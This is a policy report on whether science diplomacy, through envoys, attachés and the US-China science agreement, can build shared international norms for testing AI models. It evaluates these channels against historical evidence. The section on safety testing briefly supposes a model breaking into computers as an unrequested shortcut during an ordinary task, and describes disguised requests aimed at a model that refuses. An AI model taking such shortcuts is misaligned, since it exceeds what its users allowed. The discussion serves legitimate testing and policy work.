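# Can science diplomacy build shared international norms for AI safety testing?

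## What are science diplomacy channels, and what would a shared norm for AI testing be?

Science diplomacy means using scientific contact to serve foreign policy, and foreign policy to support science. Governments practise it when they post scientists to embassies, sign research agreements or let their physicists meet a rival's physicists. Most of this work concerns ordinary subjects such as energy and climate, but some has dealt with technologies that states threatened each other with, above all nuclear weapons. Science diplomacy could now be extended to advanced AI. Governments have begun to test AI models for dangerous abilities, but one government's test is of little use to another that does not understand the method or believe the result. This section explains who speaks through each channel and what states would have to agree on.

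### Three kinds of science diplomacy, later two

Science diplomacy is much older than its name. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of science, appointed a Foreign Secretary in 1723 to correspond with scientists overseas, and Britain sent its first accredited scientific representative to Washington in 1941. For *Romancing science for global solutions*, Rungius and Flink (2020) searched the main citation databases and the archives of *Nature* and *Science* and found only two uses of the phrase "science diplomacy" between 1945 and 2000. They credit its later spread mostly to a group around the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a large scientific society. The group's members wanted to reform the State Department and repair the American image abroad after the interventions in Iraq and Afghanistan.

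AAAS and the Royal Society held a two-day meeting in London in June 2009, with almost 200 delegates from twenty countries, and published what became the standard definition the following January. In the Royal Society's *New frontiers in science diplomacy* (2010) they divided the subject into three kinds:

- *Science in diplomacy* is scientific advice to the people who make foreign policy. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose volunteers assess published research for governments, is the usual example.
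- *Diplomacy for science* is the help that diplomats give to research across borders. They negotiate the shared cost of a machine too expensive for one country, such as the ITER fusion reactor, or sort out visas and patents for a small team.
- *Science for diplomacy* is scientific cooperation that governments undertake to improve relations. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, enabled some of the first postwar contacts between German and Israeli scientists and kept links to the Eastern bloc open.

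An AI testing effort between rivals would involve all three kinds of science diplomacy. Experts would tell negotiators what a test can measure, diplomats would arrange for the experts to meet, and at least one of the governments would probably hope for better relations as a by-product.

That kind of overlap is one reason the two bodies replaced their scheme fifteen years later. The Royal Society's *Science diplomacy in an era of disruption* (2025) concedes that people mixed up the three similar names and that real activities often fell under more than one. The new scheme has two dimensions. "Science impacting diplomacy" covers scientific advice and the cooperation that improves relations. "Diplomacy impacting science" covers what governments do to research, including obstructing it through sanctions, visa restrictions and conditions on funding. This only partly removed the overlap, because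 the second dimension also includes research agreements signed to improve relations, and unofficial talks, even though cooperation that improves relations belongs to the first.

The change in assumptions matters more than the change in categories. In 2010 the two bodies held that scientific values "are the same the world over", and they treated military uses of research mainly as a barrier to overcome. In 2025 they said science diplomacy could serve rivalry as well as cooperation, doubted that leading scientific nations share the same research values, and asked scientists to respect security limits. One of their examples is the renewed science agreement between the United States and China, which leaves out AI and semiconductors.

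They also point out that governments owned the technologies of earlier arms races, whereas private companies control much of the technology in the new one. This makes AI testing harder in practice, because a government that promises a rival that it will test a model may first have to get the model from a company, which may not agree.

Gluckman, Turekian and colleagues (2018), in *Science Diplomacy*, found the original three categories imprecise in practice and instead grouped actions by whose need they serve: the nation's own, a need it shares across a border, or the world's. This grouping may be more useful here. A shared AI test is easy to describe as a global need, but it will get further if officials in each country can also defend it as a national one.

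### The channels and who speaks through them

A science envoy is an eminent scientist whom a government sends abroad for a short term to build scientific ties. In the United States, the Secretary of State selects the envoys, who usually serve for a year. The Meridian International Center's *U.S. Science Envoy Program* counts 34 envoys in more than 70 countries since 2010. Envoys have other jobs, and some serve only a few days a year. According to the U.S. Department of State (2014), they "travel as private citizens" and advise the White House and the department on opportunities for cooperation. They can therefore make contacts abroad and report back, but they cannot commit the government to anything.

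A science attaché, also commonly called a counsellor, is an embassy officer who handles science and technology in the host country. France appoints working scientists to these posts, while the United States appoints career diplomats. *Science Counsellors, Attachés, Advisers, and Envoys in Embassies*, a course unit from the European science diplomacy training project S4D4C, lists five functions: gathering and analysing information, putting scientists in touch, promoting the home country's research, receiving delegations and advising the embassy. Diplomats act under the 1961 Vienna Convention, as another S4D4C unit, *How to Get Started?*, explains, and usually have immunity. Attachés speak for their government and on its instructions. They can carry a proposal and do the preparatory work for a memorandum, but their ministries decide whether to sign it.

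Gathering information is a legitimate part of a science diplomat's job, so a rival that receives a friendly question about how it tests AI models has to wonder what the question is for.

A bilateral science agreement sets the terms of research cooperation between two governments, usually without providing funding. The U.S. Department of Energy's *International Commitments Primer* describes such agreements as umbrellas that name broad areas of work, within which agencies make more specific arrangements. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* estimates that about 30 agency-level protocols and 40 sub-agreements accompany the US-Chinese agreement, on subjects that include nuclear safety, standards and metrology (the science of measurement). Governments represent themselves in these agreements and can make binding commitments if they choose.

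Scientists do not control the process, though. *Responsibilities of President* and the section after it in the U.S. Code give the Secretary of State primary responsibility for major science agreements and require the Secretary to weigh national security and commercial links alongside scientific merit. Security and trade agencies must get a chance to review a proposed agreement before negotiations start. The officials most worried about helping China would therefore see an American proposal on AI testing before China did.

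Diplomatic talks have three levels of formality. In official talks (track 1), delegates speak for their governments and can commit them, within their instructions. In semi-official talks (track 1.5), officials attend in a private capacity, so they can suggest ideas that their ministries remain free to disown. In unofficial talks (track 2), private experts speak only for themselves. The best-known example of track 2 is Pugwash, a series of conferences on nuclear weapons and world affairs that began in 1957.

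Unofficial channels can still have ties to government. At the Cold War meetings between the American and Soviet academies of science, both sides acknowledged that they would report back to their political leaders. The Royal Society and AAAS concluded from that experience that the outside participants have to remain credible and influential, and that officials have to recognise that the unofficial effort has a role. Vaughan Turekian and Peter Gluckman, both former government science advisers, argue in Issues in Science and Technology's *Science Diplomacy and the Rise of Technopoles* that official and unofficial diplomacy have become intertwined. One of their examples is the US National Academy of Sciences, a private body that helped to mediate the Obama administration's approach to Cuba.

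In a joint technical exercise, specialists from two or more states carry out the same measurement, or try out a method together, and compare results. American and Soviet experts worked together on technology for verifying arms control, and Britain and Norway later worked together on verifying disarmament. The participants speak for their laboratories or agencies, and only on technical matters. Taking part doesn't commit a state to anything afterwards, but it produces shared data and some tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people pick up by working together and can't fully write down.

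### What an AI safety test is

AI safety testing means measuring, before or after release, whether an AI model can do dangerous things, tends to do them, or can be made to do them. Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model could help a criminal break into computers. Its AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models or develops methods for testing them, builds 100 practice servers, each with a hidden flaw, and tells the model to break into them. Each break-in is a task. The evaluation protocol is the written procedure for the test. It specifies the wording of the instructions, the software tools the model may use, the number of attempts at each server, and the scoring rule, such as one point for each server from which the model retrieves a secret file. If the model retrieves 40 files, it scores 40%.

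That number means very little without the protocol. Take a model with a one-in-five chance of breaking into any of the servers on a single attempt. An institute that allows one attempt will report a score of about 20%. An institute that allows ten attempts, and counts a server as broken if any of them succeeds, will report

$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^{10} \approx 0.89,$$

or 89%, for the same model on the same servers. This is an idealised case, since it treats the attempts as independent. A real model that fails once often fails for a reason that will recur, so the real gap would usually be smaller. It could still be the difference between a model that a government waves through and one that it tries to stop.

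Scores also vary by chance. If two institutes each draw 100 tasks from a large common pool, a score near 40% has a standard error of about five percentage points, so one institute could report 36% and the other 43% without either having made a mistake.

Testers' skill is harder to standardise. Capability elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, so that a test does not understate its abilities. Testers rephrase instructions, supply better tools and study failed attempts. Two teams can follow the same written protocol and get different scores because one is better at elicitation.

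The practice servers measure what the model *can* do. To learn what it *tends* to do, testers might give it an ordinary office task on a network where breaking in would be a convenient shortcut, and count how often it takes the shortcut without being asked. To learn what it can *be made* to do, they might take a version that refuses to attack anything and try to persuade it with disguised requests. Two governments could therefore both announce that they had tested a model for hacking, even though they had measured quite different things.

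### How states could bring their tests into line

In AI research "alignment" usually refers to whether a model's behaviour matches what people want. Here it refers to states and their tests. Five steps lead from separate national tests to a shared norm:

1. *Shared vocabulary.* Testers in different states mean the same thing by "attempt", "success" or "safeguards off".
2. *Shared protocols.* They agree on a written procedure that each of them can run.
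3. *Comparable results.* When they run it on the same model, their scores agree within the error that chance would produce, or they can explain the gap.
4. *Acceptance of each other's results.* One government relies on another's score without repeating the test, for instance in deciding whether to allow a model on its market.
5. *An expectation that every state tests.* A government that let a powerful model out untested would owe the others an explanation.

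Rivals have agreed on shared vocabulary before, on a subject at least as sensitive as AI testing. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control compiled the first Chinese-English glossary of nuclear security terms to prevent misunderstandings in later exchanges. Both sides could agree to the glossary probably in part because it didn't limit any weapons.

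Scientists can do most of the work on vocabulary, protocols and comparison if their governments let them meet and share enough. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which governments founded in 2024 under another name, has already run joint tests. Acceptance, however, depends on whether governments trust each other's results. A government that relies on a rival's score has to believe that the rival elicited the model's full ability and reported what it found. A rival whose own companies built the model has reasons to do neither.

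States don't have to take the steps in order. Governments could declare that every state should test advanced AI, even if they had not yet agreed on what counts as a test. Such a declaration would commit them to little, because each government could choose a test that its own companies were sure to pass.

Incident notification is a separate goal and should be measured separately. It means that one state warns another when something dangerous has happened, following agreed rules on what to report and when. Two states could set up a warning line for AI incidents without sharing any tests, or use identical tests and still hide their accidents from each other. Both goals depend on a shared vocabulary, however, because a warning is useful only if the state receiving it understands its terms.

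### Norm, standard and treaty

A shared norm is a standard of conduct that states expect of one another and mostly follow, whether or not it is law. A technical standard is a document that sets out how to do something, such as run and score the server test. Engineers can publish an excellent standard that no government feels obliged to use. A treaty creates a legal duty. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) counts an American undertaking as an international agreement only if the parties intend it to be legally binding and to fall under international law. It cites the 1975 Helsinki Final Act as a document that has political or moral weight but does not meet these criteria.

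Treaties, standards and norms are distinct, but they can support one another. A treaty might require its members to test while leaving the method to a standard, and a norm might develop without a treaty. For AI, states would probably try non-binding documents first, and some of those will be on record. According to the congressional auditor GAO, US agencies have had to report many non-binding instruments since September 2023 so that Congress and the public can see them.

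A signed text is weak evidence of a norm, however, and so is common practice. If the United States and China both test their models because each fears an accident at home, they have similar habits but not a shared norm. Better evidence would be that a government tests even when it has reasons not to, for example when testing delays a release that a leading domestic company badly wants. It would also help to see that when a state skips a test, others complain, and the state makes excuses or denies the lapse rather than replying that testing is nobody else's business. Customary international law has a similar standard, since states must generally follow a practice and do so out of a sense of legal obligation. The standard for a norm is lower because the sense of obligation can be political. For the norms this report considers, rivals would also have to complain to each other about lapses and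 feel the need to excuse their own. If only allies hold each other to a rule, they have a club norm, which is worth having but does not settle how to deal with the country they worry about most.

### Is science diplomacy more than an ideal?

All this assumes that scientific contact can change what governments do, but a group of scholars doubts that anyone has shown it can. Doubts about the evidence are as old as the standard definition of science diplomacy. In *New Frontiers in Science Diplomacy 2009* (2010), a writer for the science news site SciDev.Net who attended the 2009 London meeting complained about how quickly scientists drop their demand for evidence when they discuss policy.

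Rungius and Flink give the fullest version of the criticism. They argue that the promoters of science diplomacy, mostly practitioners and scientific societies, describe science as naturally cooperative, rational and peaceful, and then offer it as a cure for selfish politics. They say this mistakes the ideals of science for its practice and leaves unclear how the means are supposed to produce the ends. Ruffini (2020), in *Conceptualizing science diplomacy in the practitioner-driven literature*, found that mainstream accounts overstate cooperation and under-report the use of science for competition. The most important criticism for AI testing comes from the policy researcher Jerneja Penca, whose objections appear in S4D4C's *A Critical Reflection on the Science Diplomacy Discourse*. She points out that the three-part scheme does not explain how scientific cooperation leads to better relations.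 Flink (2022), in *Taking the pulse of science diplomacy and developing practices of valuation*, calls for proper evaluations and advises democracies to stop hoping for soft influence over authoritarian states.

According to S4D4C's summary, the critics object to the concept of science diplomacy and the way people use the label, not to the practices behind it. Flink himself, in Leiden University's *Actions and Lofty Promises of Science Diplomacy*, speaks well of the low-key work that attachés have done for decades and worries that inflated promises will damage it.

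Practitioners have conceded much to their critics. The Royal Society and AAAS list the criticisms in their 2025 report, including naivety and buzzword-making, and accept that their earlier framework was too optimistic. Gluckman, now president of the International Science Council, goes further in *Science diplomacy* (2026), writing that science diplomacy must generally start from national interests, "otherwise it will likely fail". He and Turekian have proposed a "transactional" version to replace the older talk of building bridges (Gluckman and Turekian, *Rewiring science diplomacy*).

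This answers the charge of idealism better than the charge of missing evidence. For the 2025 report, the two bodies gathered views for more than a year through roundtables, conferences and a special issue of AAAS's own journal. Those methods are reasonable for learning what practitioners think, but poor for learning whether any channel changed a state's behaviour. The concession makes the claim easier to check. If science diplomacy works only where it serves each side's interests, rivals should cooperate on the parts of AI testing that benefit both and stall on the parts that would help one of them catch up. It also makes it harder to credit the channels, since states with matching interests might have reached the same agreement without scientists' involvement.

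## What have science envoys, attachés and bilateral science agreements achieved?

Governments usually report the results of science diplomacy by counting outputs, such as countries visited, papers written and agreements signed. Outcomes are the resulting changes in what people do, such as a laboratory starting to send virus samples abroad or a regulator adopting a new test. A shared norm for AI testing would be an outcome, but nearly all the published evidence about envoys and attachés concerns outputs. Bilateral agreements have a longer record, and that of the agreement between the United States and China includes both changes in conduct and some serious failures.

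### Science envoys

President Obama announced the US science envoy programme in a June 2009 speech in Cairo that promised a new start with the Muslim world. The envoys would work with scientists there on energy, clean water, crops and digital records. According to Physics Today's *Science envoys five years on* (2015), 13 scientists and engineers served in the first five years and covered 30 countries, some of them outside the Muslim world. They generally spent only a few weeks in their assigned countries and brought no research money. Jonathan Margolis, the State Department official responsible for science, called every one of them "remarkably successful". His evidence was that they met the heads of scientific institutions and ministries and attracted exceptional press coverage. This shows that foreign governments welcome famous scientists, but not what the visits achieved beyond that.

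The best results came from Indonesia, through work the programme did not normally do. Bruce Alberts, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, was one of the first three envoys. Before he left, a White House staffer found $200,000 in a State Department fund. After consulting leading Indonesian scientists, his team spent it on a three-day symposium for 40 American and 40 Indonesian researchers, most of them in their thirties. Three more symposia had followed by 2015, and participants could apply for American grants to work together. Alberts's term ended in 2011, but the visits continued, with a seventh and eighth planned for 2015.

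In December 2014 the Indonesian government announced a plan to award research grants on merit, starting with about 100 a year, using both Indonesian and American reviewers. This is the closest thing to an outcome in the programme's early record, since it would change how a government spends its research budget. But it was still only a plan when Physics Today reported it, and nobody in the article credits the envoy with causing it.

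Malaysia is the other case officials cite. Rita Colwell, a former director of the National Science Foundation (NSF), met the Malaysian prime minister and urged the NSF to lend an employee for three months to help the country set up a similar funding agency. Margolis said Colwell also helped negotiate a science agreement between the two countries. The agreement is a definite achievement, but its value depends on what the two governments then did with it.

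Alberts also criticised the programme, telling Physics Today that one year is too short and that covering as many as five countries in that time can make an envoy "pretty meaningless". Alberts attributed the success in Indonesia largely to two science fellows who happened to be working at the American aid mission in Jakarta and could continue the work between visits. The State Department replied that it now assigned envoys no more than three countries, but it kept the one-year term. Such short terms would seriously hamper AI testing, because testers have to meet repeatedly, run tests, compare the results and find out why they differ.

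In 2024 the State Department chose Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist, as its science envoy for artificial intelligence, alongside envoys for fusion energy, civil space and the oceans, according to Nextgov's *State selects 4 new Science Envoys*. The article describes the department's interest in technology as partly an effort to promote common scientific standards among allies while China tries to dominate the field. Two of the other envoys described their trips at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Norman E. Alexander Family M Foundation Forum on Science and Foreign Policy*. Dawn Wright, the oceans envoy, joined a State Department delegation to Cabo Verde to discuss fisheries, shipping and undersea cables. Stephanie Diem, the fusion envoy, taught at a school in Italy and talked with nuclear physicists about funding and brain drain. Both trips made sensible use of the envoys' time, but neither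 was meant to produce an agreement.

The results of Chowdhury's term are hard to establish. The Meridian International Center, which helps the State Department run the programme, publishes totals for envoys and countries but no results for individual envoys. Neither Meridian nor Nextgov mentions a test, protocol or agreement resulting from the AI appointment.

It is also unclear whether the programme still operates. Meridian describes it in the present tense but names no current envoy. Nextgov put the total number of envoys at 30 when the department announced the 2024 group, and Meridian's undated total is 34. If Nextgov's figure left out the four newcomers, the department has appointed nobody since, and if it included them, the department has appointed four more. The first seems likelier, because little has been published about any envoy in 2025 or 2026.

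The envoy programme provides almost no evidence either way about what an eminent visitor can achieve with a rival state. Envoys went to Indonesia, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Vietnam, Thailand and Turkey, among others, and one covered Poland and the Baltic states, which border Russia. Neither Physics Today nor Meridian mentions an envoy to Russia or China.

### Science attachés

Unlike envoys, attachés work in rival capitals. In 2015 the United States had science counsellors in six places, including Moscow and Beijing. Attachés everywhere report home and make introductions. American science officers also help agencies at home negotiate agreements and carry them out, according to the National Research Council's *Diplomacy for the 21st Century* (2015), a study of science in the State Department. If the Chinese government published a draft rule on testing AI models, the counsellor in Beijing would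 get it translated, tell Washington what was new, find out which office wrote it, and perhaps arrange for an American tester to meet the drafters. None of this would change the rule, but the meeting might not happen without the counsellor.

These officers have had limited preparation. In October 2014 the United States had 223 diplomats responsible for environment, science, technology and health, up from 143 in 1999, but only 96 of them did the work full time, and some spent less than a tenth of their time on it. The State Department had mostly stopped recruiting senior scientists for the posts by the early 2000s. Officers took a two-week course before leaving. In a survey for the National Research Council's committee, more than 80% said that more intensive training would have made them more effective, and only half felt at least adequately informed when they arrived. One in five said their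 embassy had a written plan for its science priorities.

A decade later, Ruffini and Bonnafous-Boucher (2025), in *Ministries of Foreign Affairs and Science Diplomacy Training*, surveyed twelve foreign ministries and the European Commission and found that the American course still lasted two weeks. Short extra courses on cybersecurity and emerging technologies were optional. Britain gave its new science diplomats an induction of up to a week. Italy gave its attachés no training before departure, although they had unanimously asked for it. The number of attachés and counsellors ranged from none in one country to more than a hundred in another. Asked whether training in this area was sufficient, nine of the 22 respondents said no, three said yes and ten did not answer.

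The survey is small, and its authors belong to an association of current and former French science attachés, who might be expected to favour more training for attachés. Neither China nor Russia took part. But the answers agree with what American officers said ten years earlier, and the respondents had no obvious reason to make their ministries look bad.

Several ministries defended the thin training by saying that diplomats are generalists, and that experts from other departments join them when a negotiation turns technical. That division of labour is reasonable and would apply to AI too, because no two-week course will teach an officer to judge whether a foreign institute elicited a model's full abilities. The attaché would find the right people and get them visas, and staff from the AI safety institutes would have to do the technical work.

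Britain has gone furthest in giving its attachés an explicit technology brief. In 2025 it relaunched its Science and Innovation Network as the Science, Technology and Innovation Network, with some 130 people in 65 locations. Ministers named AI, quantum technology and engineering biology as reasons for the change. In *From SINners to SaiNTs*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, Ian Wiggins suspected that the new name partly described what the network already did. Wiggins also expected ministers' desire for technology partnerships to conflict with export controls designed to prevent some of them. An attaché who arranged a joint AI test would face this conflict, because nearly everything about an advanced model has both civilian and military uses.

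Some attachés have probably changed a rule or a standard, but none of these accounts measures such an effect. The National Research Council found that the State Department did not routinely collect information on what its embassies achieved in science, and Ruffini and Bonnafous-Boucher studied training, not results. Wiggins reports that the British network is widely cited as the best of its kind, but this describes its reputation. The lack of evidence is not strong evidence of failure, since much of an attaché's work is making introductions that other people later build on. Still, the case for using attachés to spread AI testing norms rests on a plausible story about how they could help.

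### How the US-China agreement works

Alberts was sceptical about envoys at first because of his experience with a formal agreement in the late 1990s. American and South African officials spent weeks preparing an elaborate text, but the American side could not get the money from its agencies to carry it out. Margolis defends unfunded agreements on the grounds that they save work. The US space and health agencies have thousands of cooperative arrangements abroad, and without an umbrella agreement they would have to negotiate data access, patents, equipment and taxes afresh each time. On this account, agreements mainly help agencies that already want to cooperate.

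The National Research Council advised the State Department to keep even relatively inactive agreements, partly because ending them publicly could do harm. An agreement can therefore last for years with hardly any scientific work done under it, which is another reason not to judge agreements by how many are in force.

The science agreement between the United States and China was backed by substantial scientific cooperation for most of the time it was in force. President Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed it on 31 January 1979, a few weeks after their countries established diplomatic relations. The Congressional Research Service describes it as the first major agreement between the two governments, and as part of an American strategy to build ties with China against the Soviet Union.

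A joint commission plans and coordinates work under the U.S.-China science agreement. It has a co-chair from each country and includes senior officials from the technical agencies. The White House science office acts for the United States and the Ministry of Science and Technology for China. The commission is supposed to meet every year, but the heads of the two offices usually lead a full meeting only every second year. Individual agencies have 30 or so protocols and 40 sub-agreements that set out the work, who pays for it and who owns the results. The original agreement, reproduced by the USC U.S.-China Institute (1979), ran for five years at a time. Under its terms, those protocols and sub-agreements would remain valid if it ended.

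One of the first protocols, on metrology and standards, is directly relevant to AI testing. The US National Bureau of Standards and two Chinese state bureaus signed it on 8 May 1979 and extended it in 1984, according to an appendix published by the National Academies. The American bureau later became the National Institute of Standards and Technology, where the United States set up its AI safety institute. The Congressional Research Service still listed standards and metrology among the agreement's fields in December 2024. So the two countries have treated measurement science as a suitable subject for government cooperation since the year they established relations, although in 1979 this did not involve measuring anything like a language model.

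### What the agreement changed

The U.S. State Department's *U.S.-China* (2009), a thirtieth-anniversary fact sheet, lists the accomplishments. Several are outputs, such as a joint working group on climate variability and the training of more than 100 American physicists at a Chinese collider, but three look more like outcomes.

During the 2009 H1N1 influenza outbreak, a Chinese disease-control official was working at the headquarters of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta, and dozens of American staff were living in China. The department says this ensured that accurate information moved quickly between the two countries. It also says that a 1998 agreement on civilian nuclear technology improved safety and emergency management in China's nuclear industry and gave outsiders a clearer view of a previously closed industry. American and Chinese researchers began studying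 birth defects together in 1991, and the Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* credits the folic acid work of that decade with the spread of vitamin supplements in pregnancy, which reduced a group of serious birth defects worldwide.

The birth-defect claim is probably the most solid of the three, because the research changed medical practice and doctors could count the results. But the research measured the effect of a vitamin, while the agreement's contribution was to give American researchers access to a very large Chinese population. It is hard to know whether they would have gained that access without it. The influenza and nuclear safety claims come from the department that negotiates science agreements, and the fact sheet doesn't compare the results with what would have happened otherwise. The mechanism is believable in both cases, though, because each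 country had a strong interest in hearing about the other's epidemics and in avoiding a reactor accident, and the staff who worked in the other country's agencies already knew whom to call.

The best-known complaint about the agreement also concerns influenza. According to the Congressional Research Service, China has reportedly withheld virus strains that American manufacturers needed for flu vaccines. In 2019 it cut off access to coronavirus research that the United States was funding at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a few months before the pandemic became known. China had chosen to share in the same field under the same agreement, but when it stopped, the United States had no practical way to make it continue. Anyone designing a system of AI incident warnings should study both the sharing and the withholding, because states will be most tempted to withhold warnings about dangerous or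 embarrassing incidents, which are the ones others need most.

A government can also sign an agreement that the ministry negotiating it lacks the authority to carry out. Mark Cohen, a specialist in Chinese intellectual property who writes the blog China IPR, points to a conflict over rights to inventions. The science agreement called for the two sides to share rights equitably, but a Chinese regulation gave any improvement to imported technology to the party that made it. The Ministry of Science and Technology had negotiated the agreement but could not fix the conflict alone, because the regulation came from China's cabinet, the State Council, which ranks above the ministry. Four decades of scientific cooperation had not resolved the conflict, but trade litigation did. China revised the regulation in March 2019, a year after the United States brought a case at the World Trade Organization.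 An AI testing agreement could face the same problem if the Chinese signatory controlled neither the data laws nor the companies.

### The Clean Energy Research Center

The largest joint project, the Clean Energy Research Center, can be seen as both a success and a mistake. The US Department of Energy and the Chinese science ministry created it in 2009 as a ten-year programme. New agreements that year covered electric vehicles, energy efficiency, renewable energy, coal and shale gas. More than 1,000 people from American universities, national laboratories and companies took part. Officials on both sides praised the center's technical advances, and a former Chinese science minister called it a model for the whole agreement.

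According to the Congressional Research Service, some American companies disagreed. They said the centre concentrated on bringing new technologies to market, gave too little thought to the American intellectual property behind them, and helped Chinese competitors, notably in electric vehicles. In 2017, US patent officials found a similar pattern across the agreement, identifying more than 400 Chinese patents tied to its projects that China had commercialised without any commercial benefit to the United States. However, a Chinese laboratory that patents its part of a joint project and then sells a product may have broken no rule, and the count does not show how much the American partners contributed. China's electric-car industry also had enormous state support and would surely have grown without the centre.

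The complaint still matters for AI, because the political question is whether one side believes the other gained more. Clean energy looked like a safe subject in 2009, when both governments wanted less pollution and neither saw car batteries as a strategic technology, as both do now. Weather research looked safe too, until lawmakers who opposed renewing the agreement compared a 2018 balloon project between the two countries' weather agencies with the balloons China used to spy on American military sites, the American Institute of Physics reported. Officials who approve a joint AI test today will expect someone to ask in ten years whether the other country gained more from it.

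The exchange of people was also lopsided. The Congressional Research Service estimates that about 124,000 graduate students from China were in the United States in 2023, compared with a reported 469 American students in China. Critics take this as proof that China used the agreement to catch up. Its defenders can answer that many Chinese graduates stayed and worked in American laboratories. Both are probably right, but neither side has shown how much of the movement depended on the agreement rather than on universities that wanted students.

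Joint publications offer a rough check on how much an agreement can do by itself. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours diplomatic restraint and wants more scientific contact with China, reports that papers with both American and Chinese authors peaked at about 55,000 in 2017 and fell to about 45,000 in 2022. The US-China science agreement was in force throughout, but the political climate changed. In 2018, for example, the US Justice Department began a campaign against Chinese economic espionage, which led many researchers to avoid Chinese partners. American papers with European Union partners grew by 21% between 2017 and 2024. US-Chinese work on advanced applications of neural networks, the technique behind modern AI, fell by 54% over a decade, one of the steepest falls. These figures suggest that the agreement had little power to protect cooperation from rivalry.

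### The lapse and the narrower agreement of 2024

By 2023 the US and Chinese governments disagreed about whether the old terms of their science and technology agreement still made sense. They signed two six-month extensions while they negotiated, let the agreement lapse on 27 August 2024, and signed a new protocol in Beijing on 13 December. It runs for five years from the date of the lapse, so it will expire in August 2029 unless they extend it. *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement* (McKenzie, 2024) reported that John Moolenaar, the Republican who chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, accused the outgoing Biden administration of limiting its successor's options. The text became public only in April 2025.

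Deborah Seligsohn and Scott Kennedy compare it with the old version in CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*. They identify three main changes, all of which the United States wanted:

- The agreement now covers only work between the two governments, and only the hard sciences. Earlier versions also encouraged cooperation between universities, in every field.
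- Each side must use its best efforts to let the other's researchers enter and leave, and to give them access to places, institutions and data. The text adds that neither side "should" arbitrarily detain or threaten them or bar them from leaving, which is the language of a recommendation.
- A new annex requires the two sides to be open with data and to share it reciprocally.

The Quincy Institute adds that agencies must review the scope of each collaboration and the data it produces, and that the parties promised what the institute calls a binding mechanism for settling disputes the agencies cannot resolve. On paper, these clauses address many of the old complaints. They probably would not have kept the Wuhan laboratory open to American researchers, because a government that wants to hide something can usually find a law or safety rule that requires it to.

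Cohen is less impressed, arguing that leaving out companies and universities removes protection from the people most exposed when relations deteriorate. Cohen also notes that the Chinese version translates "regulation" with a word for a lower kind of legal instrument, which could let Chinese ministries reopen the dispute about inventions. Cohen calls the agreement a "narrow and weak bridge" but considers it better than none. Seligsohn and Kennedy support it more warmly, but worry that it will go unused because of its narrower coverage, export controls that now reach almost every field, and cuts to American research funding.

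### Could AI test methods fit under it?

According to an Associated Press report carried by SecurityWeek, the State Department said that the agreement is confined to basic research and does not facilitate the development of sensitive technologies such as AI and quantum computing. A lawyer who wanted to include joint work on measuring AI models could probably argue that it is not "development". For example, if two government institutes agreed on how to calculate the margin of error on a test score, they would be doing statistics, which would not improve any model. The work would also satisfy the government-only rule, since the institutes are public bodies, and metrology is an established field of the agreement.

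The same lawyer would struggle with most other kinds of AI testing. A practical test of whether a model can break into computers is not basic research in the ordinary sense. Eliciting a model's best performance also teaches people how to improve models, so officials could reasonably classify it as development. The models belong to companies, which the new text leaves out. The Quincy Institute points out that the agreement also obliges each side to hand over, fully and promptly, the data that a joint project needs or produces. That rule works well for studying earthquakes, but it would alarm any official who had just learned how a domestic model could be used in an attack.

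*Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed* (Lan, 2024), an article in a Chinese state magazine, also describes the agreement as excluding AI and other critical technologies. It lists the remaining fields as climate, oceanography, geology, influenza and air quality. Both governments tell their own public that AI is excluded, so the exact wording of the exclusion matters less. Cohen also reads the American procedure as requiring clearance within the government before cooperation begins, so AI testing would need approval from agencies that had pushed for the exclusion or at least accepted it.

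The Quincy Institute suggests getting around this by sorting research into red, amber and green lists. Cutting-edge chip design would go on the red list, AI methods of potential military use on the amber list under extra safeguards, and AI ethics on the green list. The 2024 text has no such lists. If both governments adopted them, shared vocabulary and the statistics of testing could plausibly go on the green list. But a government willing to put AI testing on a green list could also just start talking to the other government about it, which is more or less what happened.

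### Where the agreement stands in 2026

The agreement remains in force, but there is little sign that the governments use it much. Cohen cites press reports from April 2025, four months after the signing, that the State Department planned to close the office in charge of bilateral science agreements. In mid-2025 Seligsohn and Kennedy described cooperation between the governments as highly constrained and expected it to stay that way. In May 2026 the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) gave a more positive account, saying that cooperation continued in a narrower form covering public health, the environment and disaster prevention. But its examples were mostly seminars, student exchanges and unofficial dialogues. It mentioned no meeting of the joint commission and no new project between government agencies, though it would presumably have included any that supported its positive account.

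Relations worsened that July, when the Pentagon added Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities to its list of foreign research institutions that it accuses of problematic activities. Of the 130 institutions on the updated list, 88 are Chinese. China's commerce ministry protested that the United States was turning scientific cooperation into a weapon, according to China Daily's *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026). The European Union has kept up a research agreement with China for 2025 to 2027 despite trade disputes, but this too covers climate and agriculture, according to *China, EU pushing ahead on joint research despite trade tensions* (Dang, 2026). Scientific agreements with China now generally seem limited to uncontroversial subjects, even for partners that have fewer disputes with it.

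The United States and China moved AI to a channel separate from their science agreement. When President Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two leaders agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a line of communication for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists both, along with tariff reductions and the arrival of two giant pandas in Atlanta, but not the science agreement.

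## When have rival states shared safety know-how about nuclear weapons?

The United States and China quarrelled even over influenza and clean energy, which are fairly easy subjects for scientific cooperation. Nuclear weapons are much harder. A warhead that goes off by accident, or because a rogue officer fires it, could spread fallout over several countries, and a government might mistake the explosion for an attack. Every nuclear state therefore has a selfish reason to want its rivals' weapons to be safe, but states that know how to prevent such detonations have often withheld the knowledge from rivals that lacked it.

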